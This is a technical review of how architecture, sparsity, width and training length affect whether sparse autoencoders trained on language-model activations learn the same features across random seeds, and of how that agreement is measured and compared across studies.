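# How architecture, sparsity, width and training length affect the consistency of sparse autoencoders across random seeds

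## What a sparse autoencoder is and why two training runs can disagree

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger model, usually a language model. It is meant to break those activations into parts that a person can label, such as "French text" or "legal citation". Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed find some of the same parts, but not all.

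Studies disagree on how different two runs are. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 hidden units on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B and found that two seeds shared only 30% of their features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs of the same "TopK" type and reached an average similarity of about 0.80, where 1 means identical. The two numbers measure different things. The 30% is the share of units whose counterpart in the other run is similar enough to pass a threshold, while the 0.80 is the average similarity over all pairs, good and bad (the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC). Song and colleagues also used smaller SAEs, with 16,384 units, on Pythia-160M, a model about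 fifty times smaller. The results can therefore both be right, although Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs do not uncover a universal set of features and Song and colleagues conclude that careful training choices make high consistency achievable.

### The network and its loss

An SAE has one hidden layer, much wider than its input. Let x be the larger model's activation vector on one token (a word or piece of a word). The encoder turns x into a long list of activations z, and the decoder builds a reconstruction x̂ from them:

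z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

E and D are matrices, e and d are bias vectors, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero and leaves the others positive. A latent is one hidden unit, with its row of E, its column of D and its entry in z. The row determines which inputs activate the latent. The column, called the decoder vector, is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Together, the columns form the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose reserve the word "feature" for the concept that a latent may represent, so separate latents in two runs can represent the same feature.

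Training minimises a loss of the form

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) penalizes activity in the hidden layer, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some limit is necessary because a hidden layer wider than the input could otherwise copy x without finding any structure in it.

### How each architecture imposes sparsity

In this literature "architecture" mostly means the choice of σ and S. Seven versions come up in the studies of seeds.

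The oldest recipe, often called the standard or vanilla SAE, uses ReLU and an L1 penalty. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the penalty, S(z) = Σzᵢ, grows with both the number and the size of the activations. Training can therefore lower the loss by making every active latent somewhat too weak, a bias known as shrinkage.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) dropped the penalty partly for that reason. Its TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of the encoder's output and sets the rest to zero. The main loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. But the selection is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the weights can swap one latent for another in the k-th place.

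BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch. It keeps the b·k largest activations across b tokens, so a complicated token can use more than k latents and a simple one fewer. This makes a token's result depend on the other tokens in its batch, which is undesirable after training. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes using a fixed threshold instead, calculated by averaging the smallest activation kept in each training batch.

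A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. The L1 penalty acts only on the firing decision, so it does not push the activations to be weaker. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that this design removed the overall shrinkage in the main settings its inventors tested.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ and outputs u if u exceeds θ, and zero otherwise. Training penalizes the number of active latents directly. Because that count changes in steps, it has no usable gradient, so training uses an approximate one (a "straight-through estimator"). As with L1, the researcher has to tune λ to reach a desired sparsity.

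P-Anneal, introduced in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), changes only the penalty, replacing it with a multiple of Σzᵢᵖ. The exponent p starts at 1, which gives the L1 penalty, and falls towards 0, where the sum approaches a count of active latents. The coefficient changes with p to keep the pressure towards sparsity roughly constant. Because P-Anneal leaves the encoder unchanged, it combines easily with other designs.

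Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested dolls, select latents as BatchTopK does, but they are trained to reconstruct x separately from each of several nested portions of the dictionary, all starting from the first latent. The early latents therefore have to cover general features without the later, specialised ones. Shi and colleagues cite a test on the model Gemma-2-2B in which this cut absorption, where a specialised latent activates in place of a general one, from 0.49 to 0.05 at equal sparsity. The variance explained fell by two percentage points.

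### Width, L0, seed and dead latents

Width is the number of latents, and the expansion factor is width divided by the length of x. The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues have between 768 and 98,304 latents and take vectors of length 768, so their expansion factors range from 1 to 128. Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. In a TopK SAE it equals k. Width and L0 are separate choices. In the GPT-2 series of Leask and colleagues, L0 stays between 35 and 44, so in the widest SAE fewer than one latent in two thousand is active on average.

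In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the seed sets only the initial weights. All their SAEs for a given model saw the same data in the same order, so the disagreement they measured comes from the initial weights alone. SAEs that share a seed can match better than they would with different seeds. Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that an earlier success in matching SAEs across neighbouring layers depended on this.

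A dead latent is one that has stopped activating. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activation, while *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) uses a cut-off of only 500,000. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a small auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Dead latents affect comparisons between seeds because they remain in the dictionary. A latent that died early has learned little from the data, so there is little reason to expect its direction to reappear in another run, and it will tend to lower any consistency score averaged over all latents.

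### Why the order of latents carries no information

The reconstruction is a sum over latents, so their order doesn't matter. Swapping two rows of E, along with the matching entries of e and columns of D, leaves the function the SAE computes unchanged. An SAE with m latents has m! such orderings, and the random initialization determines which one a run ends up with. Comparing latent 5 of one run with latent 5 of another is therefore meaningless. Researchers instead pair the latents of the two runs by similarity, then measure how closely the pairs match.

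ReLU SAEs have a second freedom, because doubling a latent's activation and halving its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Training usually removes this freedom by holding every decoder vector at length one. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) shuffled and rescaled copies of trained SAEs to check that neither freedom distorts the comparison. The pairing procedure recovered the original order every time.

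Matryoshka SAEs are a partial exception. Moving a latent from the innermost portion of the dictionary to the outermost changes the loss, so only the order within a portion is arbitrary.

### Why the loss allows different dictionaries

If reordering were the only difference between runs, a good pairing would show perfect agreement. Paulo and Belrose attribute the remaining disagreement to the non-convexity of the loss. A convex loss has only one valley, so descent from any starting point reaches the same minimum value. The SAE loss multiplies two unknowns, the decoder and the encoder's activations, and has many local optima (settings that no small change improves), so where training ends depends on where it began. They add that the discontinuity of TopK may increase the disagreement. This is a plausible reading of their results, though none of their experiments isolates it.

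Even dictionaries with exactly the same error can differ, as a small example in the survey by Shi and colleagues makes clear. Suppose the activations contain two features with perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ of length one, and the second occurs only together with the first, as "the word is *short*" occurs only with "the word starts with S". Then x is always 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. Pick any number δ from 0 to 1 and build two latents:

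- Latent 1 has encoder row w₁ − δw₂ and decoder vector w₁.
- Latent 2 has encoder row w₂ and decoder vector w₂ + δw₁.

When x = w₁, only latent 1 fires, with activation 1, and the output is w₁. When x = w₁ + w₂, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the output is (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁, which also equals x. The error is zero for every δ, although latent 2's decoder vector turns by 45 degrees as δ goes from 0 to 1. A TopK SAE with k = 2 is trained only on reconstruction error, so its loss is the same for every δ. An L1 penalty does favour one value, but that value is δ = 1, where latent 1 is inactive whenever latent 2 is active.

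Song and colleagues draw on a theorem from sparse coding that shows the dictionary is unique, up to order and scale, under three conditions. Every data point must be an exact combination of at most k dictionary vectors, no two different combinations of that size may give the same point, and the data must cover enough combinations. The example above fails the third condition because w₂ never appears alone. If it did, only δ = 0 would reconstruct it. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs on networks that solve physics equations, states that infinitely many dictionaries with more vectors than dimensions can reach the same reconstruction and sparsity, which is too strong as a claim about all data.

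Trained SAEs satisfy these conditions only roughly, and their reconstruction scores are a poor guide to whether they agree. Li trained five SAEs from five seeds on one layer of DINOv2, an image encoder. All five had nearly the same error and sparsity, leaving between 10.4% and 10.5% of the variance of the activations unexplained, with between 552 and 554 latents active. But when Li sampled latents from each and paired them with their counterparts in the other four, only 20% of the pairs had a cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder.

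Some of this disagreement may arise because runs represent the same region of activation space with different latents, just as different pairs of vectors can span the same plane. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and examined the latents that reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. Together, these latents occupied a region with fewer effective dimensions than the stable latents did, and other runs found much the same region.

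### What depends on a feature coming back

Interpretability researchers typically use a latent in one of three ways. They may label it and treat the label as a fact about the model. They may steer the model, adding the latent's decoder vector to its activations to change its behaviour. Or they may make the latent a node in a circuit, a diagram of how the model computes some output. Song and colleagues point out that such work assumes the feature is well defined across runs. If it is not, the result may describe one training run of the SAE more than it describes the model.

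In Paulo and Belrose's example from Pythia-160M, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its best available match in the second run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A good description is therefore not evidence that a feature will reappear in another run. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

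Li tested interventions directly by removing one latent's contribution from the activations, running the rest of the image model, and then repeating this with the latent's partner from another seed. The second removal reproduced the effect of the first, to within half its size, for 12%, 41% and 70% of the pairs in three settings. Partners from control SAEs with random decoder vectors never met this criterion. In the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with both similarities above 0.7 also failed to meet it, so a close match in direction does not guarantee that removing either latent has a similar effect.

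Unstable latents contribute less to reconstruction than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for their lower activity, and this still harmed reconstruction much less than switching off the stable ones. Instability is therefore less of a problem for a researcher who wants to capture most of a model's activity than for one studying a single rare feature.

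Earlier work had led researchers to expect more agreement between seeds. In 2024, Braun and colleagues reported that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty learned similar features on GPT-2 from different seeds, and in 2025 Leask and colleagues found a close counterpart for 94% of latents. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference from their own results to the earlier SAEs' smaller dictionaries and use of ReLU instead of TopK. The size explanation fits the work of Leask and colleagues, whose two SAEs had 3,072 latents each, better than that of Braun and colleagues, whose SAEs started with 46,080.

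## How agreement between runs is measured

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from how each one turns two dictionaries into a number. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train two or more SAEs with the same settings and data but different seeds.
2. Scale every decoder vector to length one.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between every latent in one run and every latent in the other.
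4. Match the latents of the two runs.
5. Summarise the similarities of the matched pairs, as an average or as the share above a threshold.

### What differs between the runs

A seed can control the initial weights, the order of the data, or both. In the main studies, it controls only the initial weights. Gerasimov and colleagues fed activations to all their SAEs in the same order, as Paulo and Belrose did. Song and colleagues describe their runs as differing only in initialization. They used three seeds per setting on Pythia-160M and two on the larger Gemma-2-2B. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained five SAEs from scratch on a single data stream for one of its checks.

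These tests are narrow. Song and colleagues note that they did not test changes in the data, domain or underlying model, and another lab repeating the work would probably shuffle the text differently or use different text. The published scores are therefore more likely to overstate than understate the agreement an independent replication would find.

Comparing SAEs that share a seed can overstate agreement much more. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained SAEs on language models before and after pruning (setting some of the model's weights to zero). After light pruning, 50–80% of latents had a counterpart, while SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shared only about 3%. The study used seed 0 as its reference for the pruning comparisons. If the SAEs for the original and pruned models started from the same SAE weights, some of the 50–80% match is due to that shared starting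 point rather than to features surviving pruning.

### Matching the latents

When every decoder vector has length one, cosine similarity equals the dot product, and comparing two dictionaries of n latents gives an n-by-n table of similarities. Song and colleagues take absolute values, so two vectors pointing in opposite directions count as identical, while Gerasimov and colleagues keep the sign. Song and colleagues borrowed the absolute value from independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals in which the sign of a component is arbitrary. In a typical SAE the sign matters, because activations cannot be negative, so a latent that adds a direction cannot replace one that subtracts it.

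Suppose two runs, A and B, have three latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Maximum-cosine matching matches each latent in A to its nearest neighbour in B. A1 and A2 both match to B1, and A3 matches to B3. Their cosines are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, so the mean maximum cosine is 0.82. Starting from B instead gives 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.78, so the score depends on which run comes first. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) removes this dependence by making the score symmetric.

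One-to-one matching allows each latent in B only one partner and looks for the pairing with the highest total similarity. A1 and A2 can no longer both match B1. Moving A1 to B2 lowers its similarity by only 0.15, while moving A2 there would lower its similarity by 0.60, so A2 is paired with B1. The pairs are A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, with an average similarity of 0.77. Choosing the most similar pair first would have matched A1 with B1 and left A2 with B2, for an average of 0.62.

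The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying all n! of them. It adds latents to the pairing one at a time. When a new latent's match is already paired with another latent, the algorithm finds the chain of swaps that reduces total similarity the least, as when A1 moved to B2 above. Paulo and Belrose used a standard implementation, the linear_sum_assignment function in the Python library SciPy.

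At a threshold of 0.7, two of the three latents in this example are shared under both rules, because A1 and A2 have a match and A3 does not. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* used a stricter rule, which accepts a pair only if each latent is the other's nearest neighbour, so only A1–B1 would pass. The study found few matches between seeds (1.1% to 3.9%), probably because its SAEs agreed less than Paulo and Belrose's, not because its rule was stricter. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, one-to-one matching paired the vast majority of latents with their nearest neighbour anyway.

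The rules can give different results when a dictionary contains near-copies. Since A1 and A2 have cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 with the same vector, their cosine with each other must be at least 0.72. A dictionary with many such copies can reach a high mean maximum cosine while covering few distinct directions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) checks for this by grouping decoder vectors that are all similar to one another, at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, and reporting the share of latents that are neither dead nor duplicated. This share is useful alongside any score based on nearest neighbours.

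For ordinary SAEs, the choice of matching rule makes little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the latents matched under each rule and found an overlap of 0.978 (latents matched by both rules divided by latents matched by either). Paulo and Belrose found their shared fraction essentially unchanged after switching to maximum cosine. The latents that scored higher under maximum cosine were those whose nearest neighbour had been matched to another latent.

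Computing time and memory are better reasons to prefer one method over the other. The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the dictionary's width, so a dictionary four times as wide takes up to 64 times as long. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to compare two dictionaries of 65,536 latents. The similarity table for that comparison has 4.3 billion entries, or about 17 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Maximum-cosine matching needs only the largest entry in each row, so a program can compute the table in blocks and discard each block after use. Gerasimov and colleagues chose it partly to reduce computation, because their 96 runs form 4,560 possible pairs.

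### From matched pairs to a score

Song and colleagues compute PW-MCC from the one-to-one matching. For dictionaries A and B with n latents each,

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max_M Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

where M ranges over all one-to-one matchings and the sum runs over the pairs (i, j) in M. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average over all pairs of runs. In their experience two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate.

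Song and colleagues tested PW-MCC by training SAEs on synthetic data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions. Applying the same formula to a learned dictionary and the true one gives the ground-truth score, GT-MCC. For both TopK and standard SAEs, PW-MCC followed GT-MCC throughout training and ended close to it. This supports using agreement as a stand-in for accuracy when the SAE has as many latents as the data has features. Nobody knows whether this condition holds for a language model. Song and colleagues also warn that a highly consistent dictionary can still misrepresent the model.

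To measure the shared fraction, Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors. They count a latent as shared only if it gets the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports this strict count and a looser one, the share of latents whose nearest neighbour has a cosine above 0.7. The looser figure is always at least as high, so comparing two papers requires checking which count each one used.

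Both measures describe a whole dictionary. To describe a single latent, Gerasimov and colleagues take one run as the anchor and count how many of the N other runs contain a close match. The reappearance probability of latent i is

p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a latent whose cosine to latent i is at least 0.7) / N

With 96 seeds, N is 95. A latent is stable if it reappears in at least 91 of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 4. In the main setting, on GPT-2, most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none, and the average was about 0.75.

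That average equals the ordinary shared fraction (under maximum-cosine matching) averaged over the other runs, so only the spread across latents adds information. A shared fraction of 75% could mean that every latent has a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, or that three quarters of latents always reappear and the rest never do. Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds. If each latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would have no match in any of the other eight (0.58 to the eighth power). The actual figure was about 35%, so some latents are far more reproducible than others, which a comparison of two runs could not have shown.

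Many runs are needed to estimate the probability that a single latent reappears in another run. With three seeds, each latent can be compared with only two other runs, so the estimate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and a latent that reappears half the time has a one-in-four chance of getting a 0. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* used three seeds in most settings, which is enough for an average over thousands of latents but gives a very coarse estimate for each one.

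Nine runs form 36 pairs, but each run appears in eight of them, so one unusual run affects eight scores. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a workshop paper on benchmarking consistency, therefore treats the pairs as dependent. Error bars calculated as if the 36 scores were independent would usually be too narrow.

### What unrelated dictionaries would score

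Two dictionaries with nothing in common still score above zero, because each latent is matched with the best of many candidates. The size of this random baseline depends on how the cosine between two random vectors is distributed. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a paper about search systems, derives this distribution, which in m dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√m. For m = 768, the length of the activation vectors in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, the standard deviation is 0.036, and more than 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.108 and 0.108.

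A latent choosing among 16,384 random candidates would nevertheless find about 20 with a cosine above 0.108. The proportion of candidates above some value t shrinks roughly like exp(−mt²/2), so the expected number among n candidates is about n · exp(−mt²/2). The best match lies near the point where this number falls to one:

t ≈ √(2 ln(n) / m)

With n = 16,384 and m = 768, the formula gives 0.16, which is slightly too high. A finer approximation gives an average best match of 0.14 to 0.15, depending on whether the sign counts.

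Dimension affects the baseline much more than width does. Quadrupling the dictionary to 65,536 latents raises the formula's value only from 0.16 to 0.17, but 16,384 latents in 128 dimensions give 0.39. An early blog post, *Research update: Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, reported that maximum cosines between dictionaries of different sizes peaked near 1 and near 0.3, and speculated that the lower peak consisted of dead neurons or artifacts of random noise. The activations had 128 dimensions and the dictionaries between 256 and 8,192 vectors, so the formula gives a baseline of about 0.3 to 0.4, which means the latents in the lower peak matched about as well as random vectors would have.

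Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derived the random baseline more exactly, to within 0.03% of measured values for dimensions from 128 to 1,024, and reported scores as multiples of it. On a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, with 128-dimensional activations, TopK SAEs reached a mean maximum cosine of 0.73, or 2.44 times random. On Pythia-410M, SAEs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times random. These multiples are not comparable across models, because the small transformer's baseline is about 0.30 and even identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times random there. A fairer measure is the fraction of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), which is 0.61 for the small transformer.

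The random baseline matters when agreement is reported as an average cosine similarity, but hardly at all when it is reported as the share of features above a threshold. In 768 dimensions, the usual threshold of 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations from zero, so random vectors would essentially never pass it.

The formula assumes that vectors spread evenly in all directions, but trained decoder vectors don't. In Gerasimov and colleagues' work, the unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 60–65% of the full space. Putting 60% of 768 into the formula raises the baseline from 0.16 to about 0.2. This adjustment is rough, but it suggests that a score slightly above the baseline is weak evidence of agreement.

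Gerasimov and colleagues therefore added a control that makes no assumption about geometry. They trained SAEs in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share collapsed across a wide range of thresholds, but it remained large on the trained GPT-2. So the agreement on the trained model doesn't come from the SAE training procedure alone. Automatic explanation scores were a much poorer test, since latents from the random model could still score highly.

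Even a score far above the baseline can be misleading. Liu tried resampling dead latents, a common technique that gives them new weights. The mean maximum cosine jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu attributes the jump to training dynamics rather than learned structure. It may have happened because resampling often points dead latents at badly reconstructed inputs, and two runs on the same data may share those inputs.

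*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* draws the practical conclusion that no single number is enough. It recommends reporting four things together:

- the reconstruction error
- the decoder similarity, next to a random baseline computed with the same matching rule
- how well matched latents agree in their activations on data not used in training
- a check against known features or against effects on the model

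The second item is included because decoder similarity can still be within 1.5% of the baseline when reconstruction appears to have stopped improving. The baseline has to use the same matching rule as the measured score. One-to-one matching doesn't give every latent its best match, so its random baseline is lower than the one for maximum cosine similarity. The third and fourth items matter because, with longer training, decoder similarity rose before agreement in activations and function did.

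### What a given cosine means

The usual threshold for matching two decoder vectors is a cosine of 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. At that angle, only 49% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The threshold is therefore quite lenient geometrically, even though random vectors never reach it.

To find out how the cosine similarity of matched latents relates to their interpretation, Song and colleagues matched the latents of two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and sorted the pairs into five bins by cosine. For each latent, they showed GPT-4.1 the ten text segments, out of 100,000 texts, that activated the latent most strongly, and asked it to explain the latent. They then asked it to rate how similar the two explanations in a pair were, from 1 to 10.

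| Cosine of the pair | Average rating of the explanations | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.71 | 0.2% |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 2.19 | 1.9% |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 3.27 | 6.0% |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.12 | 8.7% |
| 0.58 to 1 | 8.28 | 83.3% |

The explanations of paired latents become more alike as their cosine similarity rises, with the largest increase at the highest values. In one low-cosine pair, one latent responded to mathematical symbols and the other to programming code, while both latents in a high-cosine pair responded to Wikipedia category tags such as "births".

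The table is less informative about where to set a threshold. Its top bin runs from 0.58 to 1 and holds 83% of the pairs, so it can't show whether a pair at 0.65 is as trustworthy as one at 0.95. Each average also comes from only 20 sampled pairs. Because the explanations use only the strongest activations, two latents could get the same description and still differ on the weaker activations that make up most of their activity.

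Paulo and Belrose give examples closer to the threshold. In a pair at 0.75, both latents responded to percent signs. In a pair at 0.44, one responded to abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations and the other to punctuation. But they chose pairs above 0.7 where both latents had good explanations, and pairs below 0.7 where the latent from one run had a good explanation and the latent from the other had a bad one, so the examples are not evidence of how often this contrast occurs.

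Latents with similar explanations can also differ in their activity. Song and colleagues found that matched latents, especially those that fire often, tend to fire at about the same rate in both runs. But two latents can each fire on 1% of tokens without firing on the same tokens, so agreement on held-out activations is worth measuring separately.

For anyone who plans to intervene on a latent, the most relevant test is whether intervening on its match in another run has the same effect. Li suggests reporting how many matched pairs consist of latents whose removal affects the model's output in the same way, alongside how many pairs have a high decoder cosine. To save computation, Li proposes first screening pairs by how much their effects differ at the SAE's layer. The same test would work for steering.

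### When an average and a share disagree

Average cosine similarity and the shared fraction, meaning the fraction of matched pairs above a cosine threshold, can rank two configurations in opposite orders. Suppose every matched pair in the first configuration has a cosine of 0.65, while the second has half its pairs at 0.95 and half at 0.15. The first has the higher average, 0.65 against 0.55, but at a threshold of 0.7 its shared fraction is zero and the second's is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would put the first ahead on both measures.

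Real SAEs are usually closer to the second case. Paulo and Belrose found that pairs clustered at high or low similarity, with few in between. The exact threshold matters less when most pairs are far from it. When they varied the width, k and training time of their SAEs, the average similarity and the shared fraction moved in the same direction. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that the stable share fell as matching became stricter, but the ranking of the SAE types stayed the same.

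Which SAEs rank as more consistent can still depend on whether a study reports the share of stable latents or the share of unstable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues widened their SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 8.0% to 5.1%, but the stable share also fell, from 44.7% to 43.2%, because more latents ended up between the two categories. The wider SAEs therefore look more consistent if a study reports the unstable share and less consistent if it reports the stable share.

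Measured agreement also depends on which latents are included, and some studies filter out dead ones. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts a latent as alive only if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1. Live latents can also differ widely from one another, which an average doesn't show. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the 127 rarest latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, while the 33 most frequent averaged 0.96.

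Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of 0.82 for TopK on Pythia-160M, while Paulo and Belrose report a shared fraction of 42% on the same model. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner and 0.33 for the others, so the overall average must lie between those two values. The gap between the studies is therefore smaller than 42% and 0.82 suggest, but the average is still below 0.82. The SAEs of Song and colleagues, which were half as wide and trained on a different part of the model, did agree more.

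## Choosing the architecture

Four studies have compared the consistency of SAE architectures across seeds, and no architecture was the most consistent in all of them. The studies used different models, layers, widths and measures of agreement. The standard SAE, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, ranked last of seven for consistency in one comparison and first of five in another.

| Study | Model and layer | Width | Training tokens | Seeds per architecture | Measure |
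|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | GPT-2, layer not stated | about 27,600 | not stated | not stated | shared fraction |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | 500 million | 3 | PW-MCC |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 500 million | 2 | PW-MCC |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | 1 billion | 96 in the main TopK setting, otherwise not stated | stable and unstable shares |
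| *Beyond SAEs* | GPT-2, layer 9 | 6,144 | 500 million | 3 | average cosine after one-to-one matching |

Scores from different rows are not comparable, partly because the model and layer can matter as much as the architecture. Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents had a stable share of 34% on layer 4 of GPT-2 and 68% on layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. Only comparisons within one study isolate the effect of architecture.

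### ReLU and Gated SAEs ahead of TopK

On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated SAEs, both with an L1 penalty, shared more latents between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even when they controlled for the level of sparsity. Agreement changes with L0, so without this control an architecture could look more consistent only because fewer of its latents were active.

Paulo and Belrose plot this result but give no values in the text, so it shows the direction of the gap but not its size. Their shared fraction also requires the encoder vectors to match, so some of the gap could come from encoders that differ while the decoders match.

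### TopK ahead of six alternatives

Song and colleagues got nearly the reverse ranking. They trained seven architectures on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. For each architecture they tried six sparsity settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC.

| Architecture | Pythia-160M | Best setting | Gemma-2-2B | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
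| TopK | 0.818 | k = 20 | 0.790 | k = 80 |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | k = 20 | 0.740 | k = 80 |
| Gated | 0.737 | penalty 0.06 | 0.703 | penalty 0.04 |
| Matryoshka | 0.627 | k = 20 | 0.584 | k = 80 |
| P-Anneal | 0.611 | initial penalty 0.025 | 0.573 | initial penalty 0.025 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | target L0 of 40 | 0.741 | target L0 of 40 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.474 | penalty 0.06 | 0.572 | penalty 0.03 |

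This design compares the architectures at their best settings, which is useful to someone choosing between them, but it doesn't hold L0 constant. The range of settings may also have been too narrow. On Pythia-160M, five of the seven architectures did best at the sparsest setting tried (k = 20 for TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, and the largest penalty for P-Anneal and ReLU). Even sparser settings might have raised their scores, so reporting the scores to three decimal places overstates how certain the gaps between architectures are. On Gemma-2-2B, only P-Anneal did best at its sparsest setting. All seven architectures also used the same learning rate, 0.0003, which may have suited some better than others.

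The cleanest comparison in the table is between BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which had the same best k on both models and differ mainly in Matryoshka's nested dictionary. The nested dictionary lowered PW-MCC by 0.14 on Pythia-160M and 0.16 on Gemma-2-2B. Gated and ReLU SAEs both use an L1 penalty, but Gated scored 0.26 higher on Pythia-160M, so the L1 penalty alone doesn't explain why ReLU came last.

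Dead and rarely active latents account for part of the low scores of ReLU and JumpReLU on Pythia-160M. The distribution of similarities between matched ReLU latents had a peak at zero, which Song and colleagues attribute to dead latents. JumpReLU also had several dead latents, while TopK and Gated SAEs had fewer. Discarding dead latents would probably reduce the gap of 0.34 between TopK and ReLU in the table.

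JumpReLU's score rose by 0.25 from Pythia-160M to Gemma-2-2B, while no other architecture's score changed by more than 0.10. Fewer of JumpReLU's latents may have died on the larger model, but Song and colleagues report only final scores for that model. Their work is weak evidence either for or against JumpReLU because it scored low on one model and high on the other.

TopK's and BatchTopK's scores differ by about 0.05 on both models. On Pythia-160M, BatchTopK's score was still rising when training ended, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

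### Most of the alternatives ahead of TopK

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five architectures on GPT-2. They counted stable latents, which reappear in at least 95% of other runs, and unstable latents, which reappear in at most 5%. One of the architectures, HierarchicalTopK, is a variant of TopK that trains a single dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. It ranks each token's selected latents by activation, and its loss includes the error of reconstructions that use only the strongest few, then progressively more.

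| Architecture | L0 | Unstable share | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.003 | 0.810 |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.006 | 0.764 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.028 | 0.716 |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.049 | 0.624 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.034 | 0.620 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.038 | 0.602 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.097 | 0.523 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.053 | 0.619 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.098 | 0.522 |
| TopK | 80 | 0.118 | 0.499 |

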